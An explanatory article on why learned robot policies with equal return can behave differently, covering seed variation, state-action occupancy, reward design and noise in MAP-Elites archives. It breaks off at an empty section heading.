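# Reproducible behaviour in learned robot policies: how to describe what a policy does, and why equal return can hide different behaviour

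## What does it mean for a learned robot policy to behave reproducibly?

A robot policy is the rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. In a learned policy, a training procedure rather than an engineer sets this rule, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network. The policy learns either by trial and error against a score (reinforcement learning) or by copying recorded demonstrations (imitation learning). Behavioural reproducibility is how closely the robot's behaviour repeats when it does the same task again, regardless of the score it earns.

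The definition of reproducible behaviour must leave out the score, because a policy can behave almost identically every time and still be useless. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested several kinds of learned policy on a small physical arm that had to put a green ball in a basket. One training recipe used demonstrations that began with a few idle seconds, and with the resulting models the arm never started in 106 of 110 attempts. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the formal point that a training method which always outputs the same constant policy meets any consistency requirement, so the requirement must be paired with a second criterion, such as the score.

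### The basic terms, and a cup to carry

Reinforcement learning takes its terms from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. At time step t, the robot is in a state s_t, which includes everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as joint angles, speeds and the position of a cup. The robot takes an action a_t, such as a motor command. The world then moves to a new state s_{t+1}, and the robot receives a reward r_t, a number the designer has assigned to that change. A real robot rarely has access to the whole state. Its cameras and joint sensors provide an observation, which is partial and slightly wrong.

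A rollout, often called an episode, is one execution of the policy from start to finish. The return is the total reward over one rollout, r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T, and the expected return is the average over many rollouts. Researchers usually judge a policy by its expected return.

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup to the far side of a table and must go around it, either on the left or on the right. Both routes take ten steps, and each step earns a reward of −1, so a rollout along either route returns −10. The return doesn't distinguish the two routes, although a person standing on the right side of the table would notice which one the robot took.

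A training run is one complete training of a policy. It depends heavily on random numbers, which the program generates from a starting number called the random seed. What the seed controls depends on the method. In Cowling's experiments, all models at a given data size learned from the same demonstrations, and the seed changed only the noise, the order in which training sampled the data, and, for policies trained from scratch, the initial weights. A checkpoint is a saved set of policy parameters, which anyone can load and test again unchanged.

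*GzDRL* (2026), which describes a framework for training robots in the Gazebo simulator, demonstrates the effect of the training seed. The experimenters trained a policy for a hovering task ten times, for 500,000 steps each, and saved a checkpoint every 50,000 steps. The learning curves coincided across the five runs that shared a seed but spread widely across the five that used different seeds, with everything else held fixed.

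Seeds are also used in testing, where the word means something else. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, runs the same checkpoint of each model three times, with the seeds 1, 7 and 42. The seeds set how the simulator resets, the order of the tasks and any random sampling by the policy. An average "over three seeds" may therefore describe three separately trained policies or one trained policy tested three times, and the reader has to check which.

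### Two kinds of variation

Suppose a log shows that cup-carrying robots went left in half of all rollouts and right in the other half. This could be rollout-to-rollout variation, where each checkpoint goes left in some rollouts and right in others. It could also be training-to-training variation, where each policy always goes the same way, but half of the training runs produced a policy that goes left and the rest produced one that goes right.

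The pooled log looks the same whether every policy chooses left and right equally often, or half always choose left and half always choose right. With left coded as 0 and right as 1, the variance over all rollouts is 0.25 in both cases. That variance lies entirely within policies in the first case and entirely between them in the second. An experimenter can distinguish the two only by testing the same checkpoint repeatedly.

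The person beside the table never gets used to a policy that wavers. A steady policy becomes familiar within a few passes, but the person is then caught off guard when somebody installs a retrained version that behaves differently. Variation between training runs is also a problem for engineers. Hussing and colleagues point out that when identical training conditions produce different behaviour, debugging, safety validation and reward design become unreliable, because an apparent improvement may be due to luck in a single run.

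Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for variability across training runs and variability across rollouts of a fixed policy. Their measures apply to performance scores, but the same distinction applies to motion. The two kinds of variability are easy to confuse in practice. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained agents on Atari games with ten seeds each and recorded 100 games per trained model. For some combinations of game and training method, all ten models had nearly the same wide distribution of scores. An experimenter who sampled only a few games from each model would have reported a difference between seeds, when the variation was within each model.

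Cowling found the same problem on hardware. In each of twelve tests, one checkpoint attempted the same ten ball placements twice. The outcome changed between attempts for 40 of the 120 placements, and the expected number would have been 44 if every attempt had been an independent draw at that checkpoint's average success rate. Two policies that differed only in their training seed scored 3 and 7 out of 10. The second policy, unchanged, scored 2 six days later, so the earlier gap is not clear evidence of an effect of training. These results cover only one task, and success counts do not record the path the arm took. The operator also put the balls back by hand, and the light in the room differed from day to day, so the setting was only roughly the same, as is probably the case for most robots outside a simulator.

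The field first used "reproducibility" to mean whether researchers could reproduce published results, which is not quite the same as either kind of variation. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) studied this question in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. They took ten training runs that differed only in their seeds, split them into two groups of five, and showed that the two groups could have statistically different learning curves.

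### Six places where noise comes in

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, whose subject is variation between rollouts of one policy, list six places where chance can enter. With the cup robot they look like this:

1. Dynamics: the same action from the same state leads to different next states, as when a wheel slips on a wet patch of floor.
2. Starting state: the robot sets off a centimetre to the left of its mark.
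3. Parameters: something perturbs the numbers inside the policy itself. This case comes mainly from work on evolutionary methods, some of which train a policy by trying small random changes to its parameters.
4. Reward: the sensor that scores each step errs, and records −1.1 for a step that cost 1.
5. Observation: the range finder puts the edge of the table two centimetres from where it is.
6. Action: a motor turns slightly further than the command.

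In *Don't Bet on Luck Alone*, Grillotti, Flageat and colleagues (2023) list reasons a robot's behaviour can vary between runs of the same policy: differing initial conditions, sensor noise, looseness in the joints, and actuators that do not produce exactly the commanded displacement.

The list of six is meant for analysing returns, and not every item on it affects how the robot moves. A trained policy does not normally take the reward as an input, so an error in the reward changes a rollout's recorded score but not the robot's path. During training, however, such an error can push separate runs towards different policies. Noise in the parameters is also a borderline case, since a policy with altered parameters is strictly no longer the same checkpoint.

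### Why a policy with no randomness of its own still varies

A stochastic policy outputs a probability distribution over actions and samples an action from it, so it can turn left one time and right the next from exactly the same observation. A deterministic policy always outputs the same action for the same observation, but its observations vary between rollouts. A small difference in the first observation produces a slightly different first action, which leads to a slightly different second state, and so on for the rest of the rollout.

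Such differences often stay small, but they grow large where the policy switches from one choice to another. Suppose the cup robot's policy is to go round the table by whichever side is nearer, and the robot starts in front of the middle with a random placement error whose standard deviation is 1 centimetre. The error then determines the route, and the robot goes left in about half of its rollouts even though the policy contains no randomness. If we move the starting mark 3 centimetres to the left and the errors follow a normal distribution, the same policy goes left in all but one or two rollouts in a thousand.

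In *Embodiment Shapes Rolling Behavior in a Multimodal Infant Model*, Philipp, López and Triesch (2026) trained a simulated infant to roll from its back onto its front. They then froze the deterministic policy and tested it many times, changing only a mild jitter of the limbs before the start. They sorted the rolls into patterns according to which limbs stayed still and which moved before, with or after the torso. Fewer than a fifth of the trained models kept to a single pattern over 100 test episodes, yet each model always rolled in the same direction, either left or right. Most of these policies were therefore reproducible in the direction of the roll but not in the coordination of the limbs, so a claim that a policy is reproducible has to specify which aspect of its behaviour is meant.

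Fixing every seed in a test does not guarantee an exact repeat. *WorldToken* (2026), a study of imitation learning, tested each of fifty policies three times on the same episodes with the same environment and rollout seeds. Each policy's success rate still differed between tests, typically by 1.4 percentage points and at most by 4.1. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that a common machine-learning library's deterministic setting may not cover every operation. These effects are small compared with the variation introduced when an operator puts a ball back by hand.

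### Noise that affects all policies alike, and noise that does not

Flageat and colleagues also distinguish between homoscedastic and heteroscedastic environments. The type of environment determines whether choosing a different policy can reduce the variation. In a homoscedastic environment, noise spreads the returns of every policy equally. Their example is a faulty sensor that adds a constant level of random error to the reward. The spread is equal only if rollouts have the same length, because independent errors add up with the square root of the number of steps. A cup robot that took forty steps would have twice the spread of one that took ten. In a heteroscedastic environment, the spread depends on the policy. Their example is noise in the starting state, since a small initial difference affects each policy's later behaviour differently.

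One policy for the cup robot takes the nearer side, and another always goes left. Both face the same placement error and earn −10 every time, but the error flips only the first policy's route. The infant models differed in a similar way, as the same jitter left a few of them on one pattern and moved most of them between several.

If noise affects all policies equally, searching among them will not find a steadier one, and the only remedy is better hardware or a more controlled setting. *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) notes that in some quality-diversity search tasks, where the aim is to collect many good solutions that behave differently, all solutions are equally reproducible, so the problem of preferring steadier ones does not arise. If the effect of noise depends on the policy, training can favour steadier policies.

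The classification can mislead because it considers only returns. Flageat and colleagues count an environment as free of uncertainty if its noise never affects the return. By that rule, the table with the cup has no uncertainty, because every rollout of either policy returns −10. Yet under one of those policies, the robot passes the table on different sides from trip to trip. Variation in behaviour therefore needs to be described and measured separately from variation in return.

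### The robot that fetches the ingredients

Flageat and colleagues use the example of a kitchen robot to explain why behaviour matters as well as return. To cook breakfast, the robot first has to gather the ingredients. If it always takes the same path, the person sharing the kitchen learns where it will be and when it is safe to step back from the stove, and adjusts their habits to fit. If the path instead varies randomly from one morning to the next, in exactly the same setting, the person can no longer adapt to the robot, and it may become a hazard. Yet it still gathers the ingredients every time, so its success rate is perfect and its return may not change.

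This is a thought experiment. The paper's own tests used simulated walking and running robots with nobody nearby, so we would need studies with human participants to know whether people respond this way. The example also depends on the words "exactly the same setting". If the robot goes round the other way because somebody has left a chair out, the cook can see the reason. But the cook has no way of seeing that the robot started a centimetre to the left this morning, or that its range finder misjudged the edge of the counter, so a deterministic policy that changes its route for those reasons is no easier for the cook to anticipate than one that chooses at random.

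## Why can two policies earn the same return and act differently?

The return reduces a whole rollout to one number, so policies that behave differently can easily earn the same return. To see how much the return leaves out, we can calculate it from a fuller description of behaviour, usually the state-action occupancy, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state.

### From visits to return

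If a task has no fixed end, the sum of its rewards can grow without limit, so researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t when they calculate the return. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A task that ends after a few steps, such as carrying the cup round the table, doesn't need discounting, so γ can be 1.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define the occupancy of state s and action a as the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state:

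x(s, a) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · 1(s_t = s and a_t = a) ]

Here E is the average over rollouts, and 1(…) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. When γ is below 1 and the task has no end, the occupancies of all pairs add up to 1/(1 − γ). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) multiplies the occupancies by 1 − γ to turn them into shares that add up to 1.

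Suppose the reward R(s, a) depends only on the current state and action. The expected return is then the average of Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t). This sum runs through the rollout in order of time, but we can just as well group the rewards by the pair that earned them. Each visit to the pair (s, a) at time t contributes γ^t R(s, a), so over a whole rollout the pair contributes R(s, a) times its discounted number of visits. Taking the average gives

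expected return = Σ_{s,a} R(s, a) · x(s, a)

The expected return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy, with the rewards as weights. If one policy's occupancy is halfway between those of two others, its expected return is halfway between theirs. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (2022) traces the idea of searching for the best occupancy, rather than directly for the best policy, to work by Manne in 1960.

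### Three ways round the table

In the table example, the robot chooses a side at the start and then crosses nine more cells on that side, so each trip takes ten steps at −1 each. The occupancies of three policies look like this:

| Policy | Start, turn left | Start, turn right | Each left-hand cell | Each right-hand cell | Return of every rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 |
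| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −10 |

More statistics about the return would not distinguish the three policies. They all earn −10 in every rollout, so the mean, variance, worst case and any other summary of their returns are the same. In the more usual case, only the average returns match. For example, if the left route took nine steps and the right route eleven, the coin-flip policy would still average −10, but each return would be either −9 or −11, which would distinguish it from a policy that always takes ten steps.

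The policies "always left" and "always right" differ in one decision but share only the starting cell. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki, 2020) compared pairs of policies in small artificial worlds by their average return, their actions and the states they visited. In one world, a single action determined whether a policy got through a doorway. The two policies were rated very similar when compared by their actions, although one never reached the other side. Comparing visited states also distinguished two optimal policies that took different routes.

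Occupancy can also hide differences in behaviour. Syed and colleagues prove that if a robot picks one of several policies at random at the start and then sticks to it, some single policy has the same occupancy as the mixture. A fleet in which half the robots always go left and half always go right therefore has exactly the same occupancy as the coin-flip policy, so the experimenter has to compute occupancies, too, separately for each checkpoint.

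### What an occupancy determines

Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy, because a robot can only leave a state as often as it arrives there. Syed and colleagues express this as one equation per state, the Bellman flow constraint, which they take from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes:

Σ_a x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} x(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

The left side counts all visits to s. On the right, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum counts arrivals from elsewhere. P(s | s′, a′) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to s.

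Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations is the occupancy of some stationary policy, one whose choice of action depends only on the current state. That policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in s. To prove this, Syed and colleagues hold the policy fixed and show that, for γ below 1, the flow equations then have only one solution. Both x and the policy's occupancy solve them, so the two must be equal.

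The division fails for a state that the policy never visits, because both numbers are zero. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the occupancy determines the whole policy only if the policy visits every state with positive probability. Otherwise, we can change the policy's behaviour in the unvisited states without changing the occupancy or the return.

This gap matters around people, who may move the robot. Two policies that always go left can have the same occupancy and the same return. But if somebody picks the robot up and puts it down on the right-hand side, one policy may carry on to the far end while the other turns back. Undisturbed trips would never reveal this difference.

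### Counting the freedom

In a problem with |S| states and |A| actions, the occupancy has |S| × |A| entries. The flow constraints remove one degree of freedom per state, which leaves |S|(|A| − 1). A policy has the same number of degrees of freedom, because in each state it assigns |A| probabilities that must add up to 1. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the set of occupancies has this dimension whenever all states are reachable.

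A floor of 100 cells with four possible moves in each gives 400 entries and 300 dimensions. Requiring a particular expected return adds one linear equation. If that return lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible, the policies that earn it still fill a 299-dimensional set.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the set of policy occupancies for two states and two actions. Each occupancy has four coordinates, but together they form a flat polygon. In general, the set is the convex hull of the deterministic policies' occupancies, meaning those points and everything between them. Policies with the same return lie on a straight line across the polygon, and every point on that line within the polygon is the occupancy of a policy with that return.

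A policy that may also depend on the time has even more freedom. *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2025) represents the occupancies of an N-step episode with N·|S|·(|A| − 1) coordinates, or 3,000 for a ten-step trip across the same floor. The true dimension is lower because the robot can't reach every cell by every step.

A real arm has continuous joint angles, so no finite count applies to it directly. The differences may also be small or unimportant despite the high dimension, since many of the 299 directions amount to a slightly higher chance of some pointless detour. The count proves only that a given return leaves behaviour almost entirely undetermined. Finding out which of these behaviours training produces requires experiments.

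### The best policy and the nearly best

The discussion so far covers only returns below the maximum. But training aims for the maximum, where the argument is different and at first seems much less worrying.

Two different occupancies, x and x′, earn the same return only if Σ (x − x′) · R = 0, which is one equation on the rewards. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses this to show that if the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of such a tie is zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, the probability that any pair with different occupancies ties for the highest return is also zero. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concludes that, for any given discount factor, almost every reward function has a unique optimal pattern of visits from each state.

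Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, reach a similar result by varying the environment. They find that, for any reward that is not the same in all states, all but a vanishing fraction of environments have exactly one optimal deterministic policy.

I don't think these results settle much about robots, because designers don't choose rewards or room layouts at random. They give a reward of −1 for every step and put square tables in the middle of rectangular rooms, so the mirror image of a best route is another best route. The theorem about random environments has another weakness here. A robot can't jump across a room, so most of its transition probabilities are exactly zero. The theorem guarantees nothing for a vanishing fraction of environments, and that fraction includes every environment with even one such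 zero.

The return is linear in the occupancy, so when two occupancies tie for the best return, every mixture of them does too. This is why flipping a coin between the two routes is as optimal as always taking one of them. In the extreme case, where the reward is constant and the duration is fixed, every policy is optimal.

Breaking the tie makes little difference. Suppose a rough patch of floor lowers the return of the right-hand route by 0.01. Always going left is now the only optimal policy, and a policy that goes right with probability p has an expected return of −10 − 0.01p. If we accept any policy within 0.1, or 1%, of the best return, we still accept every value of p from 0 to 1.

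The same thing happens in general. Suppose we mix the optimal occupancy with a little of the occupancy of a policy that sometimes tries every action in every state. The expected return falls in proportion to the amount mixed in, so a small enough amount keeps it within any given margin of the optimum. The mixture lies in the interior of the set of occupancies, so we can move it slightly in any of the |S|(|A| − 1) directions and it will still be a possible occupancy within the margin. The set of nearly optimal occupancies therefore has full dimension for any positive margin, although it gets thinner as the margin shrinks. *Optimization Frameworks &amp; Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) shows that, for tasks of fixed length, a policy is within a given margin of the best return exactly when its occupancy is.

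A margin of this kind is unavoidable in practice, because an experimenter estimates returns from a limited number of rollouts. Suppose the sensor that scores each step has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The return over ten steps then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The experimenter would need about 8,000 rollouts of each policy for the difference of 0.01 between the two routes to be twice its standard error, even though a person beside the table could see at a glance which side the robot is on.

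### Features that a reward leaves free

A feature of behaviour is free if changing it leaves the reward-weighted sum of visits the same. The simplest case is a feature that isn't part of the reward and doesn't affect anything that is. If the reward for carrying the cup depends only on the position of the robot's base, the robot can hold its arm tucked in or stretched out over the table without changing its return, as long as the arm doesn't slow it down. The side on which the robot passes is free for a different reason. The steps on each side count towards the reward, but their totals happen to be equal.

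Whether timing affects the return depends on the reward. If the robot receives −1 per step, every pause lowers its return. If it instead earns 1, without discounting, for delivering the cup within fifteen steps, some pauses have no effect. The robot needs ten moves, so it can pause for up to five steps in total, before any of the moves. That gives 3,003 schedules on each side of the table, all with a return of 1. Any discount factor below 1 would make the schedule without pauses the best again.

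*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a humanoid robot that can move forward by walking, hopping or dragging itself, and an arm that can reach an object from different angles. Two gaits rarely earn exactly the same return, because they are unlikely to cover exactly the same distance per second. If the difference is small, though, the designer would accept either gait.

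### Would a better reward settle the matter?

If people care which side the robot takes, the designer can include the side in the reward. This works if the new term is large enough. With an extra penalty of 1 for each of the nine cells on the right, the right-hand route returns −19, and a policy within 0.5 of the best return can go right on at most 5.6% of its trips. With an extra penalty of only 0.01 per cell, a policy within the same margin could still mix left and right in any proportion.

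A large penalty has effects the designer may not have wanted. If a chair blocks the left side and going round it takes eight extra steps, the robot will still pass on the left, because a return of −18 is higher than the −19 it would get on the right.

An experiment by Syed and colleagues shows how much of a policy's behaviour a single reward term can leave undetermined. In their simulator, a car drives on a busy three-lane highway, and three separate reward terms cover collisions, speed and leaving the road. For each term, they built a demonstration driver that was optimal on that term and mediocre on the other two. The driver optimal for collisions had none, but it drove slowly and, by the simulator's count, went off the road ten times per second.

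Two learning algorithms then learned policies from each driver's demonstrations. Both policies learned from the collision-avoiding driver scored the maximum of 5 on the collision term alone. The experimenters also scored them under 10,000 random weightings of the three terms, and one policy averaged 8.76 while the other averaged 7.26. Policies with the same occupancy would score the same under every weighting, so these two behaved differently despite their equal collision scores. The same happened with the other two drivers. Using all three terms would reveal these differences, but none of the terms specifies which lane to drive in when the speed is the same and no other car is in the way.

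Even with more terms in the reward, fixing the return at a value below the maximum still removes only one dimension, because the designer adds the terms together and the return is still a single number. To remove more, the designer would have to prescribe a separate value for each term, such as a particular average speed and a particular share of time on the left. Each independent requirement removes one dimension, and the floor of 100 cells has 300 to remove.

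Some terms added to the reward have no effect on the choice. Suppose the robot earns 1 when it steps onto the left side and loses 1 when it steps off at the far end. The two cancel, and the trip still returns −10. This is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the fact that such terms never change how policies rank. They therefore can't break a tie between two policies.

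A designer can break a tie between optimal policies by adding a reward for the one they want. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that if a deterministic policy is optimal, an arbitrarily small bonus for following it at every step makes it the only optimal one. But the designer then has to specify the right action in every state, work that learning was supposed to avoid. Syed and colleagues describe a similar extreme, with one reward term for every state-action pair. The totals of these terms are the occupancy, so prescribing them all prescribes the behaviour.

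Adding random noise to the rewards can break ties without this work. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows, for rewards averaged over time, that a small random change to the rewards almost surely leaves a single best choice of actions. The designer would have to draw the noise once and keep it for all training runs, since new noise could favour the left in one run and the right in the next. A small change in reward can also switch the optimal policy abruptly. In the two-state example of Karwowski and colleagues, the optimal policy jumped from one corner of the polygon to another once the reward had changed beyond a certain angle. An engineer who slightly adjusts a weight near a tie may thus get a robot that uses the other side of the table.

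Hand-written reward terms can also be wrong. Karwowski and colleagues optimised imperfect substitutes for a known true reward in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, optimising the substitute harder eventually made the true reward fall.

A reward that depends only on states and actions cannot express the request that the person beside the table would make, which is to pick either side but stick to it. The coin flip's expected return is always the average of the returns for always left and always right, so no such reward can rank it below both. If the designer has no preference between the sides, all three policies tie. The exception is a robot whose state includes a memory of its previous trips, because the designer can then penalise switching.

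Without such a memory, the designer needs a goal that is not linear in the occupancy. One example is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of trips on the left. It equals 1 for either fixed route and 0.5 for the coin flip. Milosevic and Scherf describe how to train on a nonlinear goal by repeatedly replacing it with an ordinary reward that matches its slope at the current policy. They demonstrated the method on a 5-by-5 grid with the opposite aim, making two policies visit different states. In the table example, a policy that currently goes left on 60% of trips would get a reward of 1.2 for going left and 0.8 for going right, which pushes it further left. A policy that started out going right more often would be pushed further right. This training could remove the variation between rollouts, but the side would still depend on which one the policy happened to use more at the start of each training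 run.

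## What does a behaviour descriptor record, and what does it leave out?

A behaviour descriptor is a short list of numbers that summarises what the robot did in a rollout, regardless of the reward. For the robot that carries a cup round a table, a single number can distinguish two policies with the same return if it is 0 when the robot passes the table on the left and 1 when it passes on the right. That number leaves out everything else about the trip, including the robot's speed and how close it came to the person at the table. Many descriptors now in use come from search methods that look for many different solutions to a problem, and were chosen to help the search.

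### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Novelty search selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones, regardless of their score. The user defines a distance between behaviours, and the method produces as many different behaviours as it can by that measure, stopping when one happens to solve the task (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*).

In a maze, for example, the user might record only where each robot ends up. A search for robots that finish close to the exit can get stuck in a dead end just behind the exit, because every way out first leads further from the exit. Novelty search doesn't reward robots for ending up in a dead end that earlier robots have already reached, so it spreads to other parts of the maze. But if two robots reach the same spot through different corridors, novelty search treats their behaviour as identical.

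MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity method, brings the score back. The user chooses a performance measure, such as the return, and a descriptor, and divides the range of each descriptor number into intervals. The intervals form a grid, the archive, with room for one policy in each cell. The search then runs as follows:

1. Generate a batch of random policies, run each one once, and put it in the cell that matches its descriptor. If several land in the same cell, keep the one with the highest return.
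2. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its policy and make a random change to the copy.
3. Run the copy once and record its return and descriptor.
4. Find the cell for that descriptor. If the cell is empty, the copy goes in. If it is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if the copy's return is higher.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the computing budget runs out.

For the cup robot, the grid needs only two cells, and a successful search ends with one policy for each side of the table. The search compares policies only within a cell, so it keeps a slow policy if no faster one has the same descriptor. A cell may stay empty because no policy has the matching behaviour or because the search failed to find one.

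### How long each foot is on the ground

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. Their main descriptor has one number per leg, the share of time that the leg touches the ground. If C_i(t) is 1 when leg i touches the ground at time step t and 0 when it doesn't, then over T steps

x_i = (1/T) Σ_t C_i(t)

The simulator recorded contacts every 30 milliseconds. The archive divided each share into five levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulated rollouts, about 13,000 cells contained a gait. When the experimenters damaged the physical robot, for example by removing a leg, it tried gaits from the archive and typically took about a minute to find one that worked.

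The search is random, so repeating it produces a different archive. In a separate test with half as many rollouts, eight runs each filled close to 13,000 cells. The number of filled cells was therefore highly repeatable, but we can't tell from this whether a given cell contained the same gait in each run.

Two gaits in the same cell can look quite different, as a robot with four legs illustrates. In a trot, diagonally opposite feet move together. In a pace, the two feet on the same side move together. Suppose each foot is down for exactly half of every stride:

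| Gait | Feet down in the first half of the stride | Feet down in the second half | Descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | front left, hind right | front right, hind left | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Pace | front left, hind left | front right, hind right | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The descriptor averages each foot's ground contact over time separately, so it doesn't record which feet are down together. An observer would notice the difference between a trot and a pace, since a pacing robot tends to rock from side to side, but MAP-Elites would put both gaits in the same cell and keep the faster one. If they are about equally fast, one run of the search may end with a trot and another with a pace, and the difference wouldn't show in the return or the descriptor.

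A fifth number, the share of time that both left feet are down together, distinguishes the two gaits because it is 0 for the trot and 0.5 for the pace. But it is also 0 for a bound, in which the two front feet alternate with the two hind feet, so the trot and the bound still share a descriptor. Adding more numbers soon makes the grid too large. The eleven descriptors that Cully and colleagues compared in simulation, including foot contact, have 63 dimensions in total. A grid with five levels for each dimension would have about 10⁴⁴ cells.

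### Descriptors that add up like rewards

The foot-contact descriptor belongs to a family that Hedayatian and colleagues call additive. An additive descriptor is the expected sum of signals that the robot produces at each step:

b = E[ Σ_t γ^t · m(s_t, a_t) ]

Here m is a list of signals, one for each number in the descriptor. The expected return is E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ], which is the same formula with the reward r in place of m. For the foot-contact descriptor, with rollouts of fixed length T and no discounting, a foot's signal is 1/T when it touches the ground and 0 otherwise.

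Everything that follows from the form of the return therefore also holds for each descriptor number. In particular, we can group the signals by state and action and get

b_j = Σ_{s,a} m_j(s, a) · x(s, a)

where x is the state-action occupancy. An additive descriptor with four numbers thus amounts to four more returns, each with its own reward. On the floor of 100 cells, where fixing a return below the maximum leaves a 299-dimensional set of occupancies, fixing four descriptor numbers as well usually leaves 295 dimensions. The descriptor is useful because someone chose the four numbers to record features of interest, but it still leaves most of the behaviour undetermined.

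The shared form also lets ordinary reinforcement learning change a descriptor. To make a robot use its front left foot less, the designer can subtract a little reward whenever that foot touches the ground. Hedayatian and colleagues train a group of policies together this way, giving each policy extra reward for moving its descriptor away from those of similar policies.

A robot's final position is also additive, because it equals the starting position plus the sum of the displacements along the way. The greatest sideways deviation from a straight line, which is similar to a descriptor Cully and colleagues tried, is not additive. A maximum depends on the whole path, so no fixed signal adds up to it unless the state records the extremes so far.

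The E in the formula averages the descriptor over rollouts, which can also hide differences in behaviour. Suppose the cup robot goes left in half of its rollouts, with a descriptor of 0, and right in the other half, with a descriptor of 1. The expected descriptor is 0.5. Read as a position from left to right, that is a path through the middle of the table, which the robot never takes. Pooling rollouts from a policy that always goes left and one that always goes right also gives 0.5, so an experimenter has to record each rollout's descriptor separately, along with the checkpoint that produced it.

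### One policy, many descriptors

*Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023) builds this variation into the search problem. Each policy has a distribution of returns and a distribution of descriptors, instead of the single return f and single descriptor d used in ordinary quality-diversity. A rollout draws one value from each distribution. The aim is to fill the archive so that the sum of expected returns is as high as possible, while each policy's expected descriptor lies in its own cell.

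By that rule, the policy that flips between left and right belongs in a cell at 0.5. Flageat and Cully therefore treat the descriptor's variance as a separate problem. If two policies have the same average, the one with the lower variance is more likely to repeat its behaviour.

A measured descriptor can vary between rollouts even when the robot's gait doesn't, for example because a faulty contact sensor misses some footfalls. On a physical robot, an experimenter would have to check the sensor against another source, such as video, before attributing the variation to the policy.

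### How luck fills an archive

MAP-Elites runs each new policy once and treats the result as exact. When evaluations are noisy, keeping the best result in each cell therefore favours policies that got lucky. Suppose 100 equally good policies for the cup robot land in the same cell. Each has a true return of −10, but the sensor that scores the trips adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.32. The highest recorded return will be about −9.2, and MAP-Elites will store that figure with the policy that received it. A better policy, with a true return of −9.5, will then fail to beat the stored figure about four times in five.

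Luck can also put a policy in the wrong cell. Suppose MAP-Elites tests the policy that flips between left and right, and the robot goes left in that one rollout, so the policy is stored in the left-hand cell. A slightly altered copy that also flips happens to go right when tested and fills the right-hand cell. The archive now appears to contain one policy for each side, but both policies can go either way. Because every trip returns −10, a consistent policy found later can't displace either of them. Flageat and Cully cite earlier work by Engebraaten and others, which found that MAP-Elites favours policies with widely varying descriptors because they spread easily to several cells.

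Grillotti and colleagues call an archive "illusory" when it contains many policies whose recorded returns and descriptors are wrong. To find out how much of an archive is real, experimenters rerun every stored policy many times and use its typical results to place it in a new, empty grid, called the corrected archive. Cells that a policy originally filled by luck stay empty in the new grid unless another policy belongs there. Earlier studies averaged 50 repeats per policy, while Flageat and Cully take the median of 512.

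Repeating tests that many times is realistic only in simulation. One test on the physical six-legged robot took about eight seconds, so testing each of 13,000 gaits 512 times would take more than a year and a half of continuous walking.

Flageat and Cully measured the effect of luck on four simulated tasks, one with an arm and three with walking robots. They summed the returns in each archive before and after correction, and MAP-Elites consistently lost the largest share of its total. On the two-legged walker, a version that only tried new random policies had a better archive after correction than MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites keeps testing close variants of the same policy until one gets a lucky result, while the random version doesn't refine its policies.

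Correction can still misdescribe a policy whose behaviour varies between runs. If the policy that flips between left and right is run 512 times, the median of the zeros and ones is either 0 or 1 unless there is an exact tie, which has a probability of only about 3.5%. The corrected archive would therefore list the policy under whichever side came up slightly more often, as if it always went that way. An average would put it in the middle of the table, and only a measure of spread would show that it goes both ways.

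### A test with two noise levels

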